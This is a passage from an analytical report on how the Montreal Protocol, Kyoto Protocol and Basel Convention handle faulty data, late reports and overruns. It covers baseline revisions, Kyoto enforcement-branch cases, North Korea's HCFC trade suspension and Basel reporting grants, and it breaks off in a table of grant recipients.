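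The decreases for Belize and Brazil are better evidence of good faith, because neither government gained a higher limit from them. Belize found that it had used the wrong unit conversions, and its corrected figure for 2021 was about a tenth of the original. The change would cut its baseline by 67 percent. Brazil asked to lower its 2022 figure by 12 percent, explaining that several export licences had been cancelled or had expired unused.

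The timing fits both error and self-interest. Many of the mistakes came to light when governments surveyed their markets to prepare plans for cutting HFCs, work that the Multilateral Fund pays for. This assistance therefore improved the data, as the managerial explanation would predict. But the surveys also came just as the limits began to apply, when a low baseline, even an accurate one, would start to restrict a country's HFC use.

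Small data errors can determine whether a Party is in breach. Bosnia and Herzegovina recorded one company's 2022 import under 2023 because the shipment cleared customs late, and a customs officer gave another company's goods the wrong tariff codes. Correcting these errors added 61,763 tonnes to the country's 2022 consumption, which raised the three-year average by about 20,600 tonnes. That increase and a small change to its HCFC baseline eliminated the country's apparent overrun in 2024.

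The committee sometimes refuses requests, but a refusal usually means the Party should come back with more evidence. By October 2024 it had considered 12 requests to change HFC baselines and found ten insufficiently documented. The Cook Islands then withdrew its request. In July 2025 the committee reconsidered nine requests and endorsed seven, but Armenia's failed again.

The standard of proof seems to depend partly on what evidence a country can provide and how much gas is involved. Tuvalu's survey found four importers who had operated without licences, one of whom had since gone out of business. The committee accepted the new figures without a full set of invoices after Tuvalu's ozone office wrote that it was confident in them. Tuvalu's revised consumption for 2022 was tiny, at 800 tonnes. Armenia wanted to add 249 tonnes of HFCs by weight in one baseline year, but its invoice covered only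 33. It belongs to a customs union whose members do not monitor trade with one another, and a government representative estimated that 90 percent of the purchases had gone through two Russian online marketplaces. Several committee members were sympathetic but worried about setting a precedent for other countries in customs unions. Armenia has arranged an independent verification, which the Multilateral Fund will pay for and which should be ready in 2027.

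Mali's request shows that even a large baseline revision may not bring a country into compliance. Mali wants to raise its HFC baseline by 273.5 percent, from 399,935 tonnes to about 1.49 million. It reported 1.77 million tonnes for 2024, so on these figures it would still be about 19 percent over the limit. By July 2026 it had supplied only signed declarations from importers, explaining that insecurity since 2012 had left it without invoices and customs papers. The committee gave it more time.

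Until July 2025, labelling figures "provisional" could also allow Parties to bypass this procedure and replace baseline data later without the usual proof. The reporting form had a checkbox for the label. The secretariat listed 18 Parties with provisional data, and the committee decided to stop recognising the label.

These revisions matter beyond the baseline years because they show how large an undetected error can be. Nigeria originally reported only about a fifth of the 2020 consumption that it later documented. If a strict limit had already applied, a report that looked complete could have hidden an overrun of that size. Customs codes and licensing have improved since then, so the same countries probably miss less today, but the secretariat has no general way of measuring how much they still miss.

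### Licensing systems that exist on paper

Licensing is supposed to prevent these errors, since a country that licenses every import should know what came in. The Kigali Amendment requires each Party to notify the Ozone Secretariat within three months of introducing its HFC licensing system. The Secretariat counted how many notifications were due and how many had arrived.

| Year | Notifications due | Received in time | Not received in time |
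| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 30 | 25 | 4 |
| 2020 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2021 | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| 2022 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 2023 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
| 2024 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The secretariat's figures for 2019 do not account for one Party. The peak in 2021 followed a rule that let developing countries delay their systems until 1 January of that year. Most of the backlog has cleared. By July 2026, 167 of the 173 Parties to the Kigali Amendment had sent their notices, and only the Central African Republic, Djibouti and San Marino were overdue.

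These cases have different causes. Djibouti had drafted a decree, but a presidential campaign and a change of government delayed it. San Marino's notice has been overdue since July 2021, and the country has not answered the secretariat's recent messages, even though they go to the same person who files its annual data. San Marino can evidently report, so the obstacle is probably the licensing law itself or a lack of interest in it. Angola had a licensing system in force all along but had not reported it.

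A Party's notice that it has a licensing system is weak evidence that the system works. In November 2025 Oman told the secretariat by email that its licensing system was in operation. The secretariat checked that the email confirmed that the system existed and was operating, and the Parties took Oman off the list. Nigeria had a licensing system in law in 2021, but its customs officers could not enforce it. The European Union proposed a standard template and a checklist of core features, but other Parties questioned the extra work and its purpose, and the discussion moved to 2026.

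### Overruns that governments reported themselves

The Montreal Protocol's compliance committee also deals with real overruns, and their number rose once data for 2024 came in. In November 2025 the Parties adopted five decisions, each on a country that had exceeded its limits. That was as many countries as in the previous ten years combined. North Korea's case concerned HCFCs, which the Protocol measures in ODP-tonnes, weighting each gas by the damage it does to the ozone layer. The other four cases concerned HFCs, which it measures in tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

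| Party | Year | Reported consumption | Limit | Excess | Position in July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mali | 2024 | 1,773,126 | 399,935 | 343% | Seeking a higher baseline |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 2024 | 45,975 | 25,280 | 82% | Within its limit in 2025, with a plan for lasting compliance from 2027 |
| Zambia | 2024 | 857,857 | 699,513 | 23% | Corrected data within the limit |
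| Tajikistan | 2023 | 457,613 | 424,270 | 8% | Over the limit again in 2024, with no plan |
| North Korea | 2024 | 51.43 ODP-tonnes | 50.7 ODP-tonnes | 1.4% | Trade in HCFCs suspended |

The requirements differed between decisions. Mali could either justify a new baseline or submit a plan to return to compliance. Tajikistan had to submit a plan, and Zambia had to explain its figures. Saint Vincent had to replace a plan that would have taken until about 2035.

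Eight months later, Zambia's breach had disappeared and Mali was disputing its limit. The other three overruns still stood. Saint Vincent had filed its report in February 2025, more than seven months early. It attributed the excess to rebuilding after a volcanic eruption in 2021, growth in tourism and a greater need for cooling. Tight import limits brought its consumption down to 17,599 tonnes in 2025 but left too little gas to service existing equipment. Its new plan therefore allows 36,002 tonnes in 2026, about 42 percent above the treaty limit, before a return to compliance in 2027.

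Israel's overrun resulted from a decision its government made openly. In November 2023 it lifted its import limits on HCFCs for defence and medical uses during the war. It consumed 4.33 ODP-tonnes in 2024 against a limit of 1.60, and acknowledged the excess when it filed its data on the day of the deadline. Consumption fell to 0.47 ODP-tonnes in 2025. The committee sent the Meeting of the Parties, scheduled for 2–6 November 2026 in Kigali, draft decisions on Israel and Saint Vincent and one approving Belize's lower baseline.

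Also, in 1995, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine themselves told the other Parties that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC use, and Russia kept producing CFCs for several years after that. The collapse of the Soviet economy caused these cases, and missing reports had little to do with them.

All these governments supplied the evidence of their own overruns. That makes it less likely that Parties usually hide breaches by withholding data, but does not rule it out, because the record would not show a breach that a government hid successfully.

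### The first trade suspension

North Korea's case combines an overrun with a long failure to answer questions. In 2020 the Parties found that it had exceeded its HCFC limits for 2019 and accepted a plan for returning to compliance by 2023. North Korea kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022 but slightly exceeded it in 2021, when it reported consumption of 58.03 ODP-tonnes against a commitment of 58.00, and production of 24.81 against 24.80. The committee has decided that even a marginal excess is a compliance issue.

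In March 2024 two North Korean representatives told the secretariat that the 2021 excess was a calculation error. The government could have filed a correction with a short explanatory note, as Zambia later did for a much larger excess, but it never did. The 2023 overrun was far more serious. The plan allowed North Korea to consume 33.20 ODP-tonnes and produce none, but it reported consuming 57.76 and producing 24.77. In 2024 it exceeded the treaty's consumption limit slightly and the production limit by about 21 percent.

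The committee had repeatedly asked North Korea for explanations and a new plan. At its July 2025 meeting, it warned that it would recommend stronger measures if North Korea did not respond. A North Korean representative attended that meeting and blamed the overruns on the loss of foreign technical and financial help. UN Security Council sanctions had stopped the aid projects. The government sent nothing further, and in November 2025 the Parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other Parties until North Korea returns to compliance or the Parties decide otherwise. They had never suspended a Party's treaty rights for non-compliance before.

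The overruns made the suspension possible, but the immediate reason was that North Korea had not answered. Its consumption in 2024 was only 1.4 percent above the limit and had been falling since 2020. Saint Vincent and Israel had far larger percentage overruns, but they explained them and were asked for plans. Silence was not the only difference, because North Korea's repeated breaches also counted against it.

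The suspension probably changed little in practice. No Party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, and a few reported small imports from it in 2025. The government called the suspension wholly unacceptable but promised to keep meeting its obligations. In July 2026 it again told the secretariat that it could not comply without the help that sanctions block. The committee asked for a reliable channel of communication and suggested an intermediary or an online workshop.

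### Gas that no report revealed

The best evidence of hidden overruns comes from air measurements. The treaty required countries to end production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010, apart from a few permitted uses. The reports they filed afterwards suggested that they had. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that global emissions had been rising since about 2012, and later measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. Nothing in the filed reports had pointed to the problem. The Parties never declared any country in breach over the emissions.

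The CFC-11 case only partly supports the enforcement school's warning about false reports, because the measurements could not show whether the national government knew. The Ozone Secretariat also treats illegal trade as a breach of national law, not as a compliance issue under the Protocol, so evidence of smuggling does not automatically become a case for the committee. None of the seven headings in the Secretariat's ten-year analysis concerns emissions measured in the air.

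The Parties did respond to CFC-11, and UNEP's executive director told the November 2025 meeting that they had acted quickly and kept the ozone layer's recovery on track. A similar discrepancy remains for HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The scientific panel's main conclusions did not change after it added measurements from 2023 to its estimates. IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes differences between measured and reported emissions as one of the more contentious subjects of the 2025 meeting.

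Too few stations measure emissions region by region. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to help run three planned stations. More stations would make it easier to trace unexplained emissions to a region, as happened with CFC-11. The committee would still need production or trade data from the country concerned to turn such a finding into a compliance case. It can collect information in that country only if the government invites it. As far as the secretariat's representative knew in July 2026, the committee had never done so.

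## Kyoto Protocol: when a data fault had serious consequences

The Montreal committee usually responds to a late or faulty report with a letter. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country could lose the right to trade emission allowances for organising its statistics badly, even when nobody suspected it of exceeding its limit. At least seven countries lost that right.

### Why the reported tonne was worth money

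Kyoto gave most industrialised countries an allowance of greenhouse gases for the years 2008 to 2012. The usual formula was

allowance = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

with 1990 as the normal base year. Each tonne of the allowance was a unit, which the country held in an electronic account system called a national registry. Governments could sell units to one another, and they could earn more by paying for emission cuts abroad. After the period ended, each country had to retire one unit for every tonne in its emissions inventory, by moving the unit to an account from which nobody could spend it again. A country met its target if it retired at least as many units as it had emitted tonnes.

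Each government kept the inventory and the registry that measured its own performance, and a mistake in one country's statistics could let another country emit more. Suppose Veldia had a Kyoto target and left a million tonnes of lorry emissions out of its inventory. It would need a million fewer units to meet its target and could sell the spare units to another country, which could use them to cover a million tonnes of its own emissions.

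For this reason a country could trade only if it had a correctly calculated allowance, a working national system for estimating emissions, a registry and up-to-date inventories. The compliance committee began work in March 2006. IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006) reported that Klaus Toepfer, the head of the UN Environment Programme, said the committee gave the Protocol "teeth" and made the trading markets more credible.

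Most flaws in the data never reached the committee. Expert reviewers first gave a country the chance to correct its figures. The guidelines quoted in UNFCCC's *Decision on the questions of implementation with respect to Kazakhstan* (2023) allowed them to refer a problem only if it concerned a mandatory rule, affected the country's commitments and remained unresolved. According to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012), reviewers examined the 2011 inventories of 36 countries, and only Slovakia's led to a new case.

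### Twelve cases, one about the target

The UNFCCC lists twelve enforcement branch cases, all of which began with a report by expert reviewers. In the table, the time to resolution runs from the final decision against the country, except for Canada, where it runs from the day the branch received the case.

| Party | Fault | Finding | Consequence | Time to resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
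| Greece | Weak national system | In breach, April 2008 | Lost trading eligibility | 7 months |
| Canada | No national registry | Fault repaired by June 2008 | None | 2 months |
| Croatia | Disputed addition to base-year emissions | In breach, November 2009 | Lost trading eligibility | 26 months |
| Bulgaria | Weak national system | In breach, June 2010 | Lost trading eligibility | 7 months |
| Romania | Weak national system | In breach, August 2011 | Lost trading eligibility | 10.5 months |
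| Ukraine (first case) | Weak national system | In breach, October 2011 | Lost trading eligibility | 5 months |
| Lithuania | Weak national system | In breach, December 2011 | Lost trading eligibility | 10 months |
| Slovakia | Faulty estimates and a partly impaired national system | In breach, August 2012 | Substitute estimate for some gases, but kept eligibility | Still open in October 2012 |
| Ukraine (second case) | No adequate final report on its first-period target | In breach, September 2016 | Had to file a plan | 12 months |
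| Monaco | Late annual inventories | In breach, August 2018 | Had to file a plan | Branch assessed the plan in November 2018 |
| Kazakhstan | No registry, weak national system, missing data | In breach, June 2019 and again January 2021 | Lost trading eligibility, and a substitute estimate | 50 months, with some faults uncorrected |
| Liechtenstein | Retired no units against its emissions | In breach, February 2025 | Deduction from its next allowance, a plan and a ban on selling | 7.5 months |

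Seven of the twelve cases concerned the national system, alone or with other faults. Monaco's case concerned significant delays in its inventories, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Monaco under the Kyoto Protocol*. Only Liechtenstein's case concerned the emission target itself. Ukraine's second case concerned the target indirectly, because the report at issue should have demonstrated that Ukraine had met it, according to the same database.

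Timing explains part of this imbalance. The branch ruled on the first eight cases before the first period ended in December 2012, so it was too early to judge whether any country had missed its target. Only the four cases since 2016 could have been about a missed target, and one of them was, at least formally.

### Greece: barred for 210 days

A contractor compiled Greece's inventory until the first half of 2007, when the environment ministry took over the technical work. Expert reviewers arrived during this handover. They could not tell who was responsible for what or whether the contractor had passed on its knowledge, and they could not meet the new staff. Greece's inventory for 2005, due on 15 April 2007, arrived on 23 November. By early 2008 the ministry had assigned part of the technical work to another contractor.

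UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) reproduces the decisions that followed. The case reached the committee on 31 December 2007, and the enforcement branch held a hearing in early March, where Greece described its new arrangements. The branch acknowledged the progress but still had doubts about the staff's technical competence and about what would happen at the next handover. Four experts advised the branch, including two from the team that had reviewed Greece.

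In April 2008 Greece filed its next inventory on time. The branch replied that filing on time did not by itself show that the national system met the rules. On 17 April the branch confirmed its finding, with one member voting against, and Greece immediately lost access to the trading mechanisms.

Greece sent a recovery plan in July, but in October the branch found it too incomplete to assess and asked for another. Meanwhile, reviewers visited Greece, and this time they met the staff. In a report published on 17 October, they concluded that the new system worked. Ministry employees would stay involved throughout the contractor's five-year contract, deputies would cover for people who left, and the ministry would archive all the inventory data. Greece applied for reinstatement on 27 October. The branch restored its rights on 13 November 2008, according to a draft of UNFCCC's *Annual report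 of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2009).

The branch penalised Greece because nobody could confirm that the office producing its emissions figures would keep working. It never found that Greece had falsified its emissions or exceeded its allowance, and the first commitment period was less than four months old when the ban began. Requiring that confirmation is a stricter standard than the Montreal committee applies to licensing systems, where it accepted an email from Oman.

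Two months later, Canada avoided a penalty by fixing its fault quickly. When reviewers visited, Canada had no national registry. It blamed its procurement rules, although it had started the purchase only in July 2007. An independent technical assessment published on 12 June 2008 found the new registry sufficiently compliant, and the branch dropped the case three days later. Its decision still recorded that Canada had been in breach when the reviewers' report came out. Canada asked the branch to delete that sentence, arguing that the branch could rule only on whether a country "is" in compliance, not whether it "was".

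A registry is software, so testers could check it against a technical standard within weeks. But Greece had to show that people in several offices would keep cooperating, and the branch wanted to see them produce an inventory first.

### Croatia: a dispute over the starting figure

Croatia's case was a legal dispute that did not concern its current emissions. Croatia had added 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, relying on a 2006 decision by the conference of the parent climate convention. The reviewers thought Kyoto's own rules did not allow the addition.

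Croatia's target was 95 percent of its base-year level, so the extra tonnes would have increased its five-year allowance by

3.5 million × 0.95 × 5 = 16.6 million tonnes

The dispute also affected the commitment period reserve, the minimum stock of units a country had to keep so it could not sell units it would later need. The branch sided with the reviewers in November 2009, and Croatia lost its trading rights.

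Croatia did not accept the reviewers' calculation for two years. In November 2011 the branch rejected Croatia's plan because the plan did not meet the terms of the 2009 decision. On 27 December Croatia said it was prepared to accept the calculation, and the branch restored its rights on 8 February 2012.

Chayes and Chayes would recognise Croatia's case as one of ambiguity, since two bodies made up largely of the same states had produced conflicting rules. Treating it as the same kind of reporting failure as a late inventory would be misleading. But it also shows that a dispute about historical data can be a dispute about how much a country may emit. Under the Montreal Protocol, Nigeria obtained a much higher limit by documenting its past imports, but documents could not solve Croatia's problem because nobody disputed the arithmetic.

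### How reviewers replaced a missing or faulty figure

When a country's inventory had gaps, Kyoto reviewers substituted their own estimate for the country's figure. This remedy, called an adjustment, was separate from suspending the country's trading rights, which does not supply missing data.

1. The reviewers identified an emission source that the country had left out or had estimated by a method that broke the rules.
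2. They told the government and gave it time to supply a better figure.
3. If the problem remained, they made their own estimate from whatever data they could find, such as fuel sales, import statistics or earlier inventories.
4. They then multiplied the estimate by a factor that made it deliberately unfavourable to the country.
5. If the government accepted the result, it replaced the original figure. If the government disagreed, the enforcement branch decided.

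Suppose Veldia reports 50 million tonnes for 2009 but leaves out its refrigerant gases. The reviewers estimate the missing emissions at 1 million tonnes and multiply by a factor of 1.12. The inventory rises to 51.12 million tonnes, and Veldia needs 1.12 million more units. If the same gap occurred in the base year, a high estimate would help Veldia by raising its allowance, so the reviewers would use a factor below one. A factor of 0.89, for example, would add only 890,000 tonnes.

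This gave a country a reason to report even an unwelcome number. If Veldia's true refrigerant emissions were 1 million tonnes, it would need 120,000 more units if it left them out than if it reported them. An AI agreement could treat missing declarations similarly. The method works only if the reviewers know that something is missing and have some data to estimate it from.

Slovakia contested two adjustments in 2012. Reviewers had rejected its 2008 and 2009 estimates for road transport and for a group of fluorinated gases used in products such as refrigerators, and had substituted their own. On 14 July the branch refused to apply the substitute for road transport but accepted the one for the fluorinated gases. The split result suggests that the branch did not automatically approve the reviewers' adjustments.

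The branch also found that Slovakia had a national system, but that some of the system's functions had been partly impaired during the review. This broke the rules on estimating emissions but did not make Slovakia ineligible to trade. Slovakia did not contest the preliminary finding. The branch approved its plan in October, but wanted to see the review of the next inventory before closing the case.

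### Did losing trading rights improve the data?

Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania lost their trading rights because their national systems were weak, and all regained them within 11 months. The four eastern European countries had a clear motive to hurry, because their heavy industry had shrunk since 1990 and left them with spare units to sell.

They had to carry out fixes, not just promise them, before the branch would restore their rights. Lithuania asked for reinstatement in June 2012, and the branch refused in July because the problem persisted. Reviewers examined its system again in late September, and the branch restored its rights on 24 October. Ukraine's first request, in January 2012, failed because it had not yet carried out every measure in its plan. The branch reinstated Ukraine in March.

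Kazakhstan had less to lose, because it had no target for the first period and no registry in which to hold units. After the branch found it in breach in June 2019, it had three months to submit a plan, which arrived almost four months late. According to the UNFCCC, the branch asked for a revision, and reviewers meanwhile found further problems, including an inventory with no section on the forestry and land-use activities covered by the Protocol. The branch declared a second breach in January 2021.

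Kazakhstan later filed the missing tables on its units and improved its national system, but the 2021 review found the land-use problem unresolved. The branch closed the case in September 2023 because Kazakhstan had never accepted the Doha Amendment, which set the targets for 2013 to 2020. Once the amendment took effect, its obligations did not apply to Kazakhstan.

These differences fit the enforcement explanation, since governments that could profit from trading repaired their systems faster. But countries with spare units may also have had more experienced statistical offices, and Greece had started to reorganise before it lost its rights. Croatia was an exception, going 26 months without trading rights because it had to give up 16.6 million tonnes of allowance to regain them. A ban worked when fixing the data cost less than being unable to trade.

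### The only breach of a target

Liechtenstein had until 9 September 2023 to retire units for its emissions in the second period, 2013 to 2020. It had retired none by then, although it held more than the 1,558,777 units it needed, according to the UNFCCC's *Preliminary finding on question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2024).

The government blamed staff turnover, lost knowledge, poor communication and trouble gaining access to a changed registry system. The branch did not accept these as excuses. In UNFCCC's *Final Decision* (2025), it held that Liechtenstein had breached its target because it had retired no units to cover its emissions. It ordered the standard deduction of 1.3 tonnes from the country's next allowance for each excess tonne, for a total of about 2.03 million tonnes if all its emissions counted as excess. The penalty had no practical effect because governments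 never agreed on a third period with allowances to deduct it from.

By then the international system that processed transfers no longer allowed retirements, so Liechtenstein could not correct the mistake by itself. In June 2025 the branch invited the system's administrator to make an exception. Liechtenstein retired the units on 9 September, two years late, and the branch closed the case that month, as UNFCCC's *Decision on resolution of the question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2025) records.

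The formal breach of the target was therefore a bookkeeping failure. The branch did not find in any of the twelve cases that a country had emitted more than the units it held could cover.

### How a country could buy its way into compliance

A country could emit more than its original allowance and still meet its Kyoto target by buying units to make up the difference.

Liechtenstein faced this choice in the first period. Mondaq's *Liechtenstein creates comprehensive climate protection act* gives its base-year emissions as 230,000 tonnes and its 2004 emissions as 271,000. Its target was 8 percent below the base year. If emissions had stayed at the 2004 level, the calculation would have been:

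| First-period calculation | Tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| Allowance: 230,000 × 0.92 × 5 | 1,058,000 |
| Emissions: 271,000 × 5 | 1,355,000 |
| Units it would have to buy or earn | 297,000 |

Liechtenstein's government doubted that domestic measures could close the gap and considered paying for projects abroad. With 297,000 extra units, the country would have complied despite emitting 28 percent more than its original allowance. The enforcement branch never had a case about Liechtenstein's first-period target.

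The low number of overrun cases under Kyoto is therefore weak evidence that countries kept their emissions down. Countries could lawfully buy units, and these purchases could pay for real reductions elsewhere. But some of the units on sale existed because eastern European industry had collapsed, and buying those did not necessarily cause any new reduction. A country could make up for an overrun by buying units, but not for a missing registry or an unreliable national system, so data faults were more likely than high emissions to end up before the branch.

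### Canada's expected overrun

Canada could have bought units too, but it told reviewers that it did not plan to make significant use of the trading mechanisms. Its target was 6 percent below base-year emissions, and its projected emissions for 2008 to 2012 were 21 percent above the base year. On those figures, it would have exceeded its allowance by about 29 percent (1.21 ÷ 0.94).

The facilitative branch was responsible for warning countries that seemed likely to miss their targets. It noted a potential problem with Canada in October 2011, and reviewers expressed strong concern the following month. Canada then gave notice that it would leave the Protocol on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first period ended.

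The branch's chair wrote to Canada on 9 February 2012 to point out that Canada was still a Party and to offer advice. Canada answered in April that it would have left by the time anyone assessed its compliance, so it saw "little value" in further discussion. It also described its new goal of cutting emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. After one more exchange, mainly about publishing the letters, the branch closed the matter in October. The UNFCCC published the correspondence in full.

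Canada therefore faced a formal hearing in 2008 over a late registry, but its much more serious expected overrun produced only four messages. Lack of administrative capacity does not explain this, because Canada knew its emissions, reported them and predicted the overrun itself. Its withdrawal supports the enforcement school's view that costly commitments need penalties. It also exposes a weakness in Kyoto's main penalty, a deduction from the next period's allowance, which has no effect on a country that will not take part in that period.

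The branch also considered warning Austria, Croatia and Italy. The warning procedure depended on review reports, which often came too late for a warning to help. In 2012 and again in 2013, the branch decided it had too little information to act on any of the three. By September 2014, newer reviews showed all three on track to meet their commitments.

### Late policy reports and the facilitative branch

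The facilitative branch's first case was South Africa's May 2006 complaint that 15 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Russia, were late with their progress reports. UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017) reports that the branch dropped the complaint against Latvia and Slovenia, which had filed by then. For the other 13, neither a proposal to proceed nor a proposal to stop won the required three-quarters majority. The case ended without a decision on whether the reports were late.

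These reports were national communications, which describe a country's climate policies and projections and are separate from the annual inventories on which trading depended. In 2007 and 2009 the committee asked the Parties' annual meeting what it could do about late reports. The meeting expressed concern and urged the countries to file, but did not answer the question. By September 2009 Luxembourg's report was nearly four years overdue.

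The branch eventually began writing letters. In July 2010 it asked Monaco whether it needed help with an overdue report. Monaco promised the report by early November, and the branch wrote again when it did not arrive. Monaco filed in March 2011. Its next report was also late, and in 2014 it told the branch that it did not need support. Slovenia, also late that year, filed before the branch had to write.

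Up to 2017, no country had asked the facilitative branch for help with its difficulties, and neither the reviewers nor the enforcement branch had sent it a case. Some countries facing the enforcement branch asked to move to the facilitative branch. The enforcement branch refused each time, saying they still had unresolved breaches of mandatory rules. The facilitative branch had corresponded with only two countries, Monaco and Canada, and both declined its help. This record is a poor test of whether assistance works, because hardly any countries received it.

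Monaco's later experience is more informative. In 2018 reviewers reported long delays in its annual inventories, and their report went to the enforcement branch. About five months later the branch issued a final decision against Monaco, which then had to file a plan. Monaco had earlier been late twice with its policy reports and received only letters. The rules assigned inventories to the enforcement branch because inventories determined how many units a country needed, and left late policy reports to a branch that could only advise.

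## Basel Convention: does assistance cure non-reporting?

The Basel Convention offers a better test of assistance than Kyoto, because its compliance committee can do little except help. In 2012 the committee began approving money for countries to improve their reporting. By 2017 three of the seven recipients were again meeting their duty to report, but there is much less evidence that countries kept reporting afterwards.

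### What a Party must report

Under the Basel Convention, a country may not let a shipment of hazardous waste leave until the importing country has consented in writing, and usually the transit countries too. Every Party must also report on the previous year before the end of each calendar year. The first part of the questionnaire covers matters such as official contacts, the national definition of hazardous waste and import bans, and the second covers quantities of waste. In 2011 the Parties noted that governments answered the first part fairly fully but did worse on the second, especially on how much waste their countries generated. The second part is harder because somebody has to find out what factories, hospitals and workshops throw away, while an official can answer the first from office files.

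The Convention sets no tonnage limit for each country, so parties cannot exceed one as they can under the Montreal Protocol. The nearest equivalent is illegal traffic, such as shipping waste without consent or with false documents.

### Who has brought the cases

A Party can bring a case about itself only after concluding that it cannot fully comply despite its best efforts. A Party with a complaint about another must first try to resolve it through consultation, and the secretariat can act only after three months of consultation have failed.

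When the Parties met in 2008, the committee had not yet received any cases. According to the Basel Convention website, the committee partly blamed its rules. It could not open a case itself, campaign groups could not bring one, and the secretariat could raise only problems with annual reports. The committee also had no money to offer, and it thought Parties did not understand that its purpose was to help them.

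The committee received its first ten cases at its eighth session. Oman submitted one about itself, and the secretariat submitted the other nine. Those nine must have concerned annual reports, since the secretariat could not yet raise anything else.

In 2011 the Parties to the Basel Convention widened the secretariat's powers for a trial period, though they did not let the committee open cases itself. The secretariat could also act if a Party had trouble naming its official contacts, notifying its definition of hazardous waste or announcing an import ban. It brought cases about contacts but never about definitions or bans. In 2019 the Parties explained that this was because a government has to send those notices only if it has something to announce, so a country that has sent no notice of an import ban may simply have no ban. Every Party owes an annual report, so the secretariat can identify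 a failure from a missing report alone. The Parties therefore let the powers over definitions and import bans lapse. This directly supports the institutional explanation, because the Parties limited the secretariat's trigger to failures that a missing document could prove.

The Basel Convention's *Current submissions* and the Parties' earlier decisions point to at least 51 cases, assuming the secretariat numbered its 2019 and 2024 cases without gaps.

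| Who brought the case | Cases | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Party, about itself | 4 | Oman once, Togo once and the Central African Republic twice, on subjects that the list does not give |
| A Party, about another Party | 0 | |
| The secretariat, up to October 2018 | 13 | Annual reports or official contacts |
| The secretariat, March 2019 | At least 14 | Annual reports, other required notices or official contacts |
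| The secretariat, November 2024 | At least 20 | Annual reports, other required notices or official contacts |

The secretariat brought about nine in ten of these cases. The number still open is less clear. The website's table of current cases lists 20 from the secretariat, but the accompanying text gives the number as only 11. Eleven of the 20 date from November 2024, and the committee took decisions on the other nine in 2024, so some or all of those nine may be closed.

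The secretariat could have brought many more cases. In June 2018, 75 Parties had not filed a report for 2014 and 81 had not filed one for 2015, yet by that October the secretariat had brought only 13 cases in total. In 2019 the Parties themselves drew attention to the number of additional cases it might be able to bring. The number of Basel cases therefore depends mostly on how many non-reporters the secretariat chooses to pursue.

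### How few reports were complete

At its ninth meeting, in November 2012, the committee noted that no Party had met its reporting obligation for both 2009 and 2010, according to IISD (2012). It proposed that 30 percent of the reports for 2011 should arrive on time and 20 percent should be complete.

The decision that the Parties to the Basel Convention adopted in 2013, after receiving the committee's report, is consistent with IISD's account. It gives the share of complete reports for 2010 as 0.6 percent, which is one report, since the Convention had fewer than 200 Parties. The Parties adopted the proposed targets for 2011 and later years, which were the same two percentages they had set for the 2010 reports and missed.

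| Reports for | On time | Complete | Complete and on time | Parties that had not reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 13.3% | 9% | Not given | Not given |
| 2010 | 15% | 0.6% | Not given | Not given |
| 2013 | 22% | 7% | Not given | 94 by October 2016 |
| 2014 | Not given | 14% | 8% | 75 by June 2018 |
| 2015 | Not given | 18% | 6% | 81 by June 2018 |

Many of the same governments do far better under the Montreal Protocol, where Parties missed the deadline for only about 11 percent of reports between 2015 and 2023.

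The Parties concluded in 2017 and again in 2019 that the overall rate of reporting had not improved since 2009, although the reports had become more complete. Their figures are slightly more encouraging. For 2013, 94 reports were still missing 22 months after the deadline, while for 2015, 81 were missing after only about 18 months. Seven Parties also filed complete reports on time for both 2014 and 2015, whereas none had met the reporting obligation for both 2009 and 2010.

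Some of that progress may come from changes in scoring. In 2017 the Parties to the Basel Convention adopted new rules for judging completeness. Under these rules, Veldia's report is incomplete if it answers a question with "no data available", but can count as complete if it gives a figure marked "estimated". In 2020 a correction to how the secretariat had checked one table moved Bolivia, Iceland and Lithuania from incomplete to complete, according to the Basel Convention's meeting papers.

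None of these scores measures accuracy. Under the 2017 rules, the committee presumes that what a Party reports is true, subject to quality control by the secretariat.

The targets can have had little influence on punctuality. The Parties set the targets for 2014 and 2015 in spring 2017, after the deadlines for both years had passed. They wanted 10 percent of reports to be complete and on time, and 20 percent to be complete, whether on time or late. They missed all of these targets too. In 2019 they raised the figures to 25 and 50 percent for the 2016 and 2017 reports, which were also already due. The committee has since classified reports for years up to 2021, and in June 2026 it had draft classifications for 2022 and 2023 before it.

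### What the grants bought

In 2011 the Parties gave three reasons for poor reporting: developing countries and former communist economies lacked capacity and training, governments did not see how the information was useful, and nothing happened to a Party that failed to report. The managerial explanation, in which most governments mean to comply but some are unable to, covers the first reason and perhaps the second. The third is closer to the enforcement explanation. A grant can deal directly only with the lack of capacity and training.

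The committee's implementation fund pays for work listed in a compliance action plan, which a country writes and the committee approves. Colombia, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and later the European Union contributed to the fund. In November 2012 the committee approved plans for Bhutan and Togo and set aside up to $50,000 for each country to make a national inventory of hazardous waste. The inventories would supply the quantities that governments found hardest to report.

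Other countries had more basic problems. At the same meeting, the committee reminded Cape Verde, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Libya and Swaziland of their duties, especially on reporting. A year earlier, the Parties had asked 15 countries, including all six of these, to designate the officials responsible for the Convention. This is good evidence that weak administration was part of the problem, since a country with nobody in charge of hazardous waste is unlikely to report on it.

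Nine countries eventually received money from the fund.

| Recipient | Later record |
| --- | --- |
| Guinea-Bissau | Complete reports on time for 2014 and 2015, and case resolved by 2019 |
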